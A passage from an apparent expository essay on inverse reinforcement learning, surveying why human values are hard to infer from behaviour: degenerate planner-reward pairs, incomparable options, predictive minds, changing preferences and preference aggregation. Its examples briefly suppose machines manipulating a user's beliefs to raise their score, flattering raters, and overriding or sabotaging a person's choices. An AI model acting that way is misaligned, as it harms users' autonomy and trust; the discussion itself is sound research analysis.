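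The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible reward functions, including absurd ones. It doesn't show that a machine with a sensible guess about Clara would do badly. One referee of the conference version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), wrote in the published reviews that this part added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and that the result about simplicity was the new and important one.

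### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. We might hope that the simplest pair compatible with Clara's behaviour is also the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing. The first combines the indifferent planner, p_π, which produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. The second uses the greedy planner, p_g, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward, R_π, gives 1 point for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the second. Its planner, −p_g, takes the action with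 the lowest immediate reward, and its reward, −R_π, takes away a point for whatever the person does.

The table below shows these three pairs for Clara, along with three others.

| What Clara wants | How she turns it into behaviour | What a machine serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be healthy | Gives in to cravings | Help her quit |
| To smoke and to please people who worry | Acts sensibly | Bring her cigarettes |
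| Nothing (0) | Would act this way whatever she wanted (p_π) | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what she does (R_π) | Takes what pays most at once (p_g) | Keep her life as it is |
| Not to do what she does (−R_π) | Takes what pays least at once (−p_g) | Stop her doing whatever she normally does |
| To be unhealthy | Pursues the opposite of what she wants, and gives in to cravings | Damage her health |

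All six pairs predict the same words to the doctor and the same cigarette after lunch.

The degenerate pairs are also close to the simplest ones possible. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Clara's behaviour is a million bits long. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to any compatible pair gives a program that reproduces her behaviour. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. We can build each degenerate pair by giving the million-bit program a short wrapper, such as "give 1 point for whatever this program does". If the wrapper takes 100 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. So a preference for short explanations gives us little reason to reject the degenerate pairs.

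This depends on the programming language. We could invent a language that gives the right pair the shortest possible name, but only if we already knew which pair was right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, one that can briefly express steps like "take the largest" or "reverse the sign".

They then argue that any pair people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains detailed information about error. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a judgment towards it. A full account of someone's planner would have to give the size of this effect in every situation, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no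 such information, since the person never makes a mistake in the first two and always does in the third.

This step is a conjecture, and I think it is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible account of Clara is complicated, but so is her behaviour. If her brain works by pursuing goals with limited means, the sensible pair could be the shortest way to generate the whole table. The degenerate pairs, which contain a program for the table, would then be slightly longer. The conference referee also asked for more rigorous support for this step, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

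One might also object that the same argument applies to physics. We could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus one "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and nobody concludes from this that physics is hopeless. But physicists mostly want predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories of gravity will always make the same predictions, we can use either one, so it hardly matters which is more probable. The six accounts of Clara also make the same predictions, but a machine would treat her very differently depending on which one it acted on.

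The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), and the two differ only by two minus signs. Suppose the signs add 3 bits. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit halves the probability, so (p, R) is 8 times as likely as (−p, −R). Nothing Clara does can change those odds, because both pairs predict all of her behaviour. But a language in which "choose the smallest" is shorter to write than "choose the largest" could reverse them. It would be reckless to let a machine use these odds to decide between helping and harming her.

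Other measures of simplicity don't seem to fix this. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs survive a penalty for slow programs, at least if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone would favour the pair in which Clara wants nothing. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that used one in half of all situations and another in the rest. In a note on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to every method machine learning engineers use to discourage complicated models, though he thinks those methods would probably fail too.

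### What a few assumptions about people can do

The theorems show that a machine can't infer people's values from observations and a preference for simplicity alone, but they don't rule out its doing so if it also has modest assumptions about people. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) complains that readers have taken the result either as irrelevant or as a claim that nobody can really know anything, and says that it is neither.

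To tell which behaviour expresses a person's values and which is error, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. We can't derive it from behaviour alone. Examples include "people are at least weakly rational" and "anchoring is a bias and not a preference".

Some normative assumptions seem too obvious to write down. One reader of Armstrong's informal version argued that picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich, instead of stabbing himself, was enough to rule out the idea that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong agreed that such examples rule out many reward functions, but said many others would remain, including many simpler than the sensible one. He suspected that by the time we had ruled those out too, we would have written the right answer by hand. The reader thought a large set of ordinary examples, plus a penalty for complexity,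 might be enough.

Assumptions that seem obvious can also be wrong. Another commenter considered the assumption that people are better at getting what they want than they would be if they acted at random. If human activity makes a terrible future more likely than random activity would, a machine that relies on this assumption will infer that people want that future.

Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a cigarette advertisement persuades Clara to smoke more. If we assume that she always acts rationally, she has learned from the advertisement about something she wants. If we assume that she wants to be healthy, it has led her to act against her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts that person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. This definition is useful, but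 it has the unpleasant consequence that a machine that correctly believes Clara is bad at pursuing her health could serve her health better by making her decisions for her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination that would count against this.

How many assumptions a machine would need is an open question. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases are enough to give it a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then read psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as being about preferences, and learn the rest from them.

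In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust, and he thinks anchoring has more in common with a taste for some food than with hindsight bias or racial bias. The machine would then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors elsewhere. It would treat a psychology paper as just another example of human behaviour. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on mislabelled pictures.

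Today's language models are evidence for the optimistic scenario in ordinary cases. If we describe Clara to one, it will usually treat the cigarette as a lapse, as most people would. It absorbed the normative assumptions behind this judgement from a vast amount of writing in which people describe each other as weak-willed, mistaken or insincere. But its agreement with people about smokers is weak evidence of how it would judge cases that people have never discussed.

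### Where the assumptions could come from

Most people who know Clara would probably agree that the cigarette was a lapse. If people can judge each other's mistakes so easily, the task can't be impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Because their theorems apply to human observers too, they conclude that people who agree about Clara must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not get from observation alone. It is encouraging that a machine could learn those assumptions by asking people. But it would then be relying on people's opinions about behaviour as well as on the behaviour, which is the main point of the argument.

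People also agree less in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values. A machine needs some way to choose between these judgments if, for example, Clara's doctor calls the cigarette a mistake and a contented smoker calls it a pleasure.

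Asking Clara what she values would not by itself settle which of the six accounts is right. Christiano's table already contains everything she would say, and the six accounts fit both her words and her actions. What she says is still the best evidence the machine has, but to use it as evidence about her values, the machine has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. That assumption is normative, even though it is usually a good one.

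A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 essay suggested a more promising version of this idea, which was to compare what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. If we assume that someone's values are the same in both cases, any difference between her actions and her judgments must come from bias in one or the other. Clara approves of quitting smoking but lights a cigarette, so a machine could infer that either her action or her judgment is biased. It would still need a reason to trust her judgment over her action. The commenter agreed that the machine would need some labels, but perhaps far fewer. Armstrong found the suggestion useful.

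Looking inside the brain might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as if his is even stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The call is rational in both cases, though her goals are opposite. If we could read her thoughts as a computer program, we could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the variables in a brain aren't labelled, so we would need a theory of what its parts represent.

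We can fully understand a program and still not know what it wants. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until someone flips the switch back. The agent might want to press the first button and be overridden by the switch, or it might want to press the second and be able to do so only when the switch is flipped. The switch might also change what the agent wants. Similarly, nicotine may have overridden Clara's preferences or given her new ones.

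Another reply is that many apparent mistakes are reasonable, given that thinking takes time and effort. A person who relies on habits and rules of thumb may be making the best use of a limited brain, which researchers call bounded or resource rationality. If this explained most biases, a machine could derive the planner from facts about the brain's limits, without a long list of human failings.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this could in theory turn many biases into sensible behaviour for the environments in which people evolved. But they think it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. It also explains some mistakes better than others. Limited attention could explain why Clara forgets her lighter, but it is a much less natural explanation for why she still smokes after thinking about quitting for ten years.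 We also can't say that she makes the best use of her brain without first specifying what she is using it for.

### Ambitious and narrow learning

Much of this difficulty comes from the size of the goal. Ambitious value learning aims for a reward function that covers everything a person cares about, while narrow value learning aims only to find out what someone wants from a limited task, such as a taxi journey.

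Christiano accepts that narrow learning works where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. The Pittsburgh taxi study is a good example, because drivers know the roads and make few large mistakes, and a passenger can say whether she arrived where she wanted to go. If the Boltzmann rule gives a wrong estimate of how a driver feels about left turns, the passenger may lose a minute, so a route planner can be useful without a complete theory of human irrationality.

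Making this reply means conceding that the method hasn't been shown to work for decisions with widespread effects. Christiano thinks it may be possible to build a solution to the larger problem from narrow pieces, and that the solution might not even be very complicated, but would take new ideas. A narrow task can also contain a difficult choice. If Clara has a machine order her weekly shopping, it has to decide whether to include cigarettes. She could tolerate a wrong decision because it would be small and she could correct it, but she couldn't tolerate such errors from a machine running her whole life.

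### What is restated and what is gained

If a machine knows everything Clara would do, asking what she values is nearly the same as asking which of her actions are mistakes. The machine could use her reward function to calculate how far each action falls short of the best one, or use her planner to rule out every reward function that would have led her to act differently. Any method that starts by assuming a planner has therefore assumed a large part of the answer. Ambitious value learning restates the problem of identifying her mistakes, and more data or computing power would not change that.

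The restated problem may still be much smaller than the original. A machine can learn from data how the world works, how people behave and which actions would serve a given goal, so nobody has to write any of that down. One normative assumption can also cover many cases. For example, the assumption that a person's calm and repeated judgment counts for more than what she does during a craving favours helping Clara to quit. It also applies to drinkers and gamblers, without anyone having to list their values.

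Narrow learning does more than restate the problem, because the passenger can check the result independently. Nobody has written down a sufficient set of assumptions for ambitious learning, or shown that a short one exists. The rule about cravings is short and sounds reasonable, but a machine following it would also help a man give up dancing if he was brought up to believe it is a sin.

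## The argument that human values are not a hidden reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann showed how hard it is to separate Clara's reward function from her mistakes. Other critics doubt that she has a reward function at all. If they are right, the method would fail even with a perfect description of human error, because a single set of numbers is the wrong way to represent what people value.

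Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, bring together many of these criticisms. They point out that IRL, RLHF and DPO all assume that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. A reward function scores one moment at a time, so its score can't depend on whether Ana is breaking a promise to Ben unless the description of the moment includes the promise. A utility function can avoid this problem by scoring a whole sequence of events. But most of the criticisms are about giving every outcome a single number, which a utility function still does.

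### Options that cannot be ranked

A reward function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy, honesty and other basic values have no common measure. Spizzirri uses this claim against value learning. If Berlin is right, nobody can fix a reward function by finding better weights for these values, because no correct weights exist.

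The philosopher Ruth Chang tests for this problem by improving one of the options slightly. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, applies the test to a choice between teas. Suppose Ben tastes a jasmine tea and a rooibos and doesn't think either is better. Then someone offers him a slightly better jasmine. He prefers it to the ordinary jasmine, but he still has no preference between it and the rooibos. If having no preference means that two teas are equally good, then:

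u(jasmine) = u(rooibos) = u(better jasmine)

But Ben prefers the better jasmine to the ordinary one, so their numbers can't be equal. The rooibos must then have a different number from at least one of the jasmines, which gives Ben a preference he doesn't have. So no utility function describes all three of his attitudes.

A machine using IRL would still assign a number to each tea. Suppose it watches Ben make each comparison equally often, and he picks at random whenever he has no preference. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule fits his choices best when the better jasmine is worth about 0.76 points more than the rooibos, and the rooibos about 0.76 points more than the ordinary jasmine.

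| Comparison | How often Ben picks the first | What the fitted numbers predict |
|---|---|---|
| Better jasmine or ordinary jasmine | 100% | 82% |
| Better jasmine or rooibos | 50% | 68% |
| Rooibos or ordinary jasmine | 50% | 68% |

Despite the poor fit, Ben may have a utility function that changes from morning to morning, so that he strongly prefers flowery tea on some days and rooibos on others. If these swings are large compared with the difference between the two jasmines, he will make exactly the choices in the table. So we can't tell from his choices alone whether the teas are impossible to rank or whether he ranks them differently each day.

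It hardly matters which explanation is right when the choice is about tea, but it can matter when the stakes are higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If a machine treats its fitted numbers as her preference, it may keep steering her towards one life when she hasn't decided which is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

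One objection is that preferences like Ben's are irrational because other people could exploit them. Ben might swap the better jasmine for the rooibos, since he has no preference between them, and then swap the rooibos for the ordinary jasmine for the same reason. He would end up with a tea he likes less than the one he started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from Thornley and Petersen: never accept something worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this rule, Ben can make the first swap but not the second, so incomplete preferences needn't make anyone exploitable.

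Chang thinks the teas are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Options on a par are very different in kind but broadly similar in value, and people can still choose between them for good reasons. More information won't always settle the choice, since Ben already knows how both teas taste to him. A more precise definition won't settle it either. We can decide whether a strange vehicle counts as a bus by defining "bus" more narrowly, but nobody should decide whether a child goes into foster care that way.

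Chang would have machines pass such choices to people. Suppose a hiring program finds that one candidate is more productive, another is more creative and better in a team, and the two are on a par overall. The hiring committee then commits itself to productivity, and the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put the first candidate ahead. Chang thinks the committee's commitment creates a new value, so even a perfect prediction of the committee's decision couldn't replace the decision itself. This is a serious challenge to predictive models of people, but it depends on a contested theory of the will. Chang allows that the design might be useful even if the theory is wrong.

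The best reply from within IRL is to learn several values instead of one. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of named values. Their method learns a separate reward for each value and then each person's weights:

reward for this person = w₁ × R₁ + w₂ × R₂ + …

They tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The method can describe two drivers who agree about what makes a road safe but care about safety to different degrees. This improves on using a single reward for everyone. But the weighted sum is still a single number, so each driver can rank every pair of routes, and the method can't describe Ben's attitude to his teas.

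A machine could avoid this by not adding the separate rewards together. It would rank one option above another only if it was at least as good on every value and strictly better on at least one. It would then rank the better jasmine above the ordinary one, but would not rank the rooibos against either. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, because the machine must eventually choose. It will have to apply hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision would take too long.

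This objection is weaker than it looks, because the machine can make the easy comparisons itself and ask only about the hard ones that matter. When a hard comparison doesn't matter, as with Ben's tea, it can choose at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward is often adequate for a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Incomparability is therefore mainly a problem for ambitious value learning.

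### What people want and what they ought to want

Chang describes a man who always puts himself first. Even if we corrected his factual errors, fixed his logic and gave him a vivid imagination, he might be just as selfish. A machine that served his preferences perfectly would help a narcissist get his way. A more accurate estimate of his preferences wouldn't change that, because facts about what he wants don't entail what anyone ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 for an openly moral standard, under which a machine does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

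*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises a different objection, that preference models record what someone chose but not why. It argues that this makes it hard to tell whether a change in the person's values is progress. The reasons also help predict what the person will want in new situations.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) offers a way to recover some of those reasons. He notes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. Other people can infer that he values this from his wish to stay healthy and unhurt. He concludes that a machine should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour.

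In his main example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Ordinary IRL might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx instead calculates the value of an outcome as whatever it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things she cares about. Suppose that catching flu would cost Miriam 20 points, and that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Then:

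value of being vaccinated = (0.10 − 0.04) × 20 = 1.2

Suppose a woman values a vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. If she learns that the vaccine doesn't work, its value to her falls to zero, but she still wants to avoid flu. A machine that represents this distinction can predict that she will want a better vaccine, even if nobody has invented one yet. This approach still infers values from behaviour, but it replaces the flat list of rewards with a structure of ends and means.

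A machine might use the same structure to estimate someone's *idealised* preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed. It could replace her false beliefs with true ones and recalculate what she would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies a more ambitious version of this idea to humanity as a whole. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. Approaches like this can still use IRL to gather evidence, but they aim to find idealised preferences instead of the reward function that explains what people do now.

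Idealisation works well for simple mistakes. If Ben reaches for a carton of milk without knowing that it has gone off, nearly everyone would agree that the machine should serve what he would want if he knew. The right approach is less clear when he has to reflect on his values. If hearing two arguments in a different order would lead him to a different conclusion, there is more than one idealised Ben, and someone has to choose between them. Nobody can ask the idealised Ben whether the machine has correctly identified what he wants. De Font-Reaulx himself leaves open whether a machine should help a man smoke if he wants to only because he falsely believes smoking is harmless.

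Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet standards for a good assistant that people have agreed on, rather than maximise anyone's preferences. A good assistant admits that it doesn't know everything its user wants, leaves the hard choices to her and refuses to help her harm others. They argue that RLHF already works a little like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether it is what they personally want.

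Under this proposal, an assistant would still have to learn something about its user's goals to be helpful. But the standard for good help would come from people's judgments about assistants, and IRL would supply only part of the information needed to meet it. The proposal handles the case of the selfish man better than preference learning does, but it is much vaguer, because two people can agree that an assistant should respect its user's values and still disagree about nearly every difficult case.

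### Goals mixed up with beliefs

De Font-Reaulx's method requires a machine to separate what Miriam believes about vaccines from how much she dislikes flu. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Jan Kulveit doubts that human minds separate beliefs from goals this way. If the brain works by predictive coding, the same mechanism produces both, and a firmly held expectation can work as a goal, as the heating controller's did.

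People can have expectations like this that they would be glad to lose. Kulveit describes someone whose mind strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who therefore acts in ways that bring them about. For example, a man who is sure nobody at a party will like him may stand in a corner and leave early. IRL would probably infer that he prefers to be alone. We would rather say that he wants company and has a false belief about his chances, but in Kulveit's model that expectation also drives his behaviour, so it functions partly as a goal.

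Kulveit also thinks that a mind has many parts that track different things, such as hunger or social status, and that a person's behaviour results from how these parts interact. A utility function may fit one part well but be a poor description of the whole person. Two players in a repeated game who each do what is best for themselves can end up with an outcome that neither wanted. If the parts of a mind get stuck in the same way, the person's behaviour doesn't reveal a goal of the whole person.

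This makes it risky for a machine to ask people what they want. If Ana's wish to impress her colleagues competes with her wish to rest, a question about her career may bring out the first and a question about her weekend the second. A machine that chooses the questions can therefore influence which wish determines her answer. Kulveit says people are more consistent in narrow matters, such as trading shares for money, than when they weigh money against free time and friendship.

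Kulveit calls all this a best guess and says he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. One commenter replied that predictive coding adds little, since standard decision theory already has trouble separating beliefs from desires. The commenter also thought that if a mind is a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, this would be "a win", because a machine could look for a fair division between them. This approach would still use IRL, but on the parts of a person. But nobody can watch the parts act separately, and someone would still have to decide whether a craving for cigarettes should count in the division.

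### Preferences that change

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods of fine-tuning language models for treating human preferences as uniform and unchanging. IRL can handle some changes without much difficulty. If Ana tries oat milk for the first time and likes it, we can say that she has learned about a preference she already had. It is harder to say this about a woman who stops wanting an education because nobody around her will let her have one.

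Machines can also cause the changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At each step, showing them is worth −100 by Bob's original standards. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he will judge it to be worth +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0, and that the system scores each step by Bob's standards at the time. Ten steps of conspiracy theories then score:

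−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

The system therefore does best by converting him, even if it plans only three steps ahead. The same ten steps score −1,000 by his original standards and +1,000 by his new ones.

The system in this example hasn't misread Bob. Carroll and colleagues assume that it knows both of his reward functions and exactly how its actions will change him. It still has no neutral way to decide which reward function to serve. They compare eight possible rules and find a flaw in each:

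| Whose judgment the machine serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step |
| The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| The person's as it would have developed without the machine | It gives up on helping him develop any better than that |
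| The person's at each moment, with no influence on his preferences allowed | It may do almost nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | It may still use clickbait, and it can't plan ahead |
| One version of the person that a designer thinks is right | The designer has to choose the version |
| Every possible version's, each of which must do at least as well as without the machine | It may never act, because the versions disagree |

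Coherent extrapolated volition falls under the seventh rule. Carroll and colleagues also show that serving a fixed set of preferences can lead someone to abandon them. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

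Some of these rules resemble methods already in use. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time scores each recommendation by the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF is closer to the second rule, because people judge an answer after reading it. This may be one reason chatbots learn to flatter.

The numbers don't show whether influence is good or bad. Suppose a boy hates piano lessons until he learns to play, and then loves them. We could describe him with the same two reward functions as Bob, but most people would approve of the lessons. Any rule that permits the lessons and forbids converting Bob must use information besides the numbers.

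Russell, who co-wrote the paper, had warned in 2019 that a machine built to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. He and his co-authors propose including preference change in the model rather than giving up on machines that serve preferences, and suggest that later versions could let people's reward functions score the changes. Ana, for example, might be happy for a documentary to change her mind about eating meat but not for flattery to do it. This reply keeps the basic approach of IRL and gives the machine more to infer. Its weakness is that a machine might also change Ana's mind about which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

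Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That is a good reason to think an acceptable assistant is possible. But an AI assistant, unlike a friend, might be able to test thousands of ways to change Ana's mind on a simulation of her before trying one.

### Many people, one machine

Suppose a machine has somehow found perfect, unchanging reward functions for Ana, Ben and Clara, who are planning a holiday together. It still needs a rule for combining them. The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each person and the machine all follow the standard rules of expected utility, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone else does, then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

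U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because that is what people would choose if they didn't know which person they would be. But equal weights have no clear meaning unless we can compare one person's scale with another's. Doubling all of Ana's numbers wouldn't change her choices, but it would give her twice as much influence on the holiday.

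RLHF combines people's preferences without anyone choosing a rule openly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to her favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. The totals are:

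- A: 60 × 2 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- C: 40 × 1 = 40

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If the developers had left out C, A would have won 60 to 40. So the result depends on which answers the developers happened to compare, and a more accurate reward model wouldn't change this.

The question people were answering also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most saying yes. That may be a good measure of what users would enjoy, but not of whether the chatbot should write the stories. Developers might give copyright holders a veto. When developers ask which remarks are harmful, they might give more weight to the people the remarks target, who often know more about the harm. Both are moral choices about whose judgment should count.

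Inferring preferences one person at a time may also be a mistake. Kulveit suggests that much of what people want is for their preferences to fit with other people's. If Ana and Ben each want to go to the seaside mainly because they think the other does, adding up their preferences will count a wish that neither has independently. He proposes that machines learn from whole groups of people who know each other, which would extend IRL rather than replace it.

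Disagreement is the weakest of these objections to a hidden reward function, because it would remain even if everyone had one. Any method of serving many people, including elections and courts, has to settle whose wishes prevail. A defender of IRL can reasonably say that inference supplies the information and that people should choose, through politics, the rule for combining it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method could help by showing whether two groups give different weights to the same values. But a defender who says this has to give up the hope that a machine could find out what humanity wants just by watching it.

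Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up the search for humanity's combined preferences and instead have many different AI systems, each following standards that the people it affects have agreed on. They think no single machine could calculate how to satisfy everyone, no company or government has an incentive to build one that serves all people impartially, and trying to do so would concentrate far too much power. People with very different ideas of a good life can often agree on how a medical assistant should behave, but they will find it much harder to agree on how an assistant should answer questions about abortion. For such cases, the proposal needs a rule for settling disagreements just as much as IRL does.

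## How far assumptions about human error make values recoverable

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to a machine given no information about how people turn their values into behaviour. Most defenders of value learning would give it some. Suppose that people do have reward functions and that we know roughly how they err. How much could a machine then recover, and how badly could it go wrong if the information we gave it was slightly false?

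### When the machine knows how people choose

Even if a machine knows exactly how a person chooses, her behaviour doesn't determine her reward function. One reason is *reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They showed that this leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, whatever Φ is.

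To see why, suppose Φ is 10 at Ana's café and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. When Ana arrives at the café, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. If she leaves at the next step, it takes away 10 points, which are worth 9 after discounting. If she stays forever, it takes away 1 point at every step, which also totals 9 after discounting. The bonus always cancels, so shaping gives her no reason to act differently.

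The bonus can stop cancelling out if the machine attaches it to the wrong thing. Suppose the machine has learned that setting off for the café earns 9 extra points and that being there loses points. If the road is then blocked, so that Ana always ends up back at home, setting off still earns the 9 points, but she never reaches the café to lose any. A machine acting on this reward function would send her out again and again.

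Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much is left undetermined. They assume that the person follows a version of the Boltzmann rule for decisions with later consequences, where λ measures how random her choices are. Pick any list of numbers v, one for each state, to stand for how good it is to be there. Exactly one reward function then gives those values and produces her policy π:

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states)

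With 100 states and 5 actions, the machine has to find 500 rewards. The person's policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

The missing information is about how much of an action's appeal lies in the action and how much in what follows. Suppose Ana chooses each evening between a run and television, and a run makes her feel better the next day. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives:

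log-odds of running = enjoyment of the run + γ × next-day benefit

Ana runs on 98% of evenings, so her log-odds of running are about 4. She might enjoy running by 4 points and get no later benefit, or she might dislike it and run for the later benefit. Suppose she has a sister with the same reward function but less patience. Ana's discount factor γ is 0.9 and her sister's is 0.5. Her sister runs on half of all evenings, so her log-odds are 0. Only a benefit of 10 and an enjoyment of −5 fit both sisters.

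Cao and colleagues prove that observing two people with the same rewards but different discount factors, or one person in two sufficiently different environments, usually determines the reward function up to a constant, which never affects a choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two and for three people. Under some conditions, watching one person up to a known deadline is enough, because later benefits explain less of what she does as the deadline approaches.

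These results need settings that differ substantially. Suppose the sister's γ were 0.88. Her log-odds would be 3.8, and the machine would have to infer the benefit from a difference of 0.2. If each estimate of the log-odds could be off by 0.1, the inferred benefit could be anywhere from 0 to 20. With the original γ of 0.5, the same errors would put it between 9.5 and 10.5.

The machine also needs the correct discount factors. If it used 0.7 for the sister, it would infer a benefit of 20 and an enjoyment of −14, which fit her behaviour just as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in a toy environment with two experts. Every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward function that fitted the behaviour, and about 40% of these functions generalised badly to new tasks. But when the researchers used their full sets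 of demonstrations, only the true discount factors fitted.

### What a wrong assumption can do

In practice, the machine's model of human choice will be wrong to some degree, which researchers call misspecification. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 warning by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans that the wrong model of error can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Steinhardt and Evans also warn that missing information, short records of behaviour and long-term plans can mislead a machine even about someone who makes no mistakes.

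Suppose Clara walks past her usual bakery because she has heard that it failed a hygiene inspection. A machine that doesn't know this will conclude that she no longer likes the bread. If it observes her only in the week before an exam, when she studies instead of seeing her friends, it may conclude that she dislikes them. If she is taking three years of evening classes to change career, a machine that observes only one term may infer that she loves lectures, because she gives up money and sleep for them and gets nothing else in return during that term.

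Correcting for a bias that someone doesn't have can be just as misleading. Shah and colleagues return to the graduate student who misses a deadline because he underestimated how long the paper would take. If the machine assumes instead that he overvalues immediate pleasure, it might infer that he enjoys writing through the night. It could then delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

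*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to measure how much a wrong model of human error harms reward inference. A robot inferred the rewards of simulated people with various kinds of irrationality, using either the correct model or the Boltzmann rule. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one environment, a short-sighted person went to the nearer of two rewards because she couldn't see the farther one. Using the Boltzmann rule, the robot concluded that the farther reward couldn't be much better, although she had never considered it.

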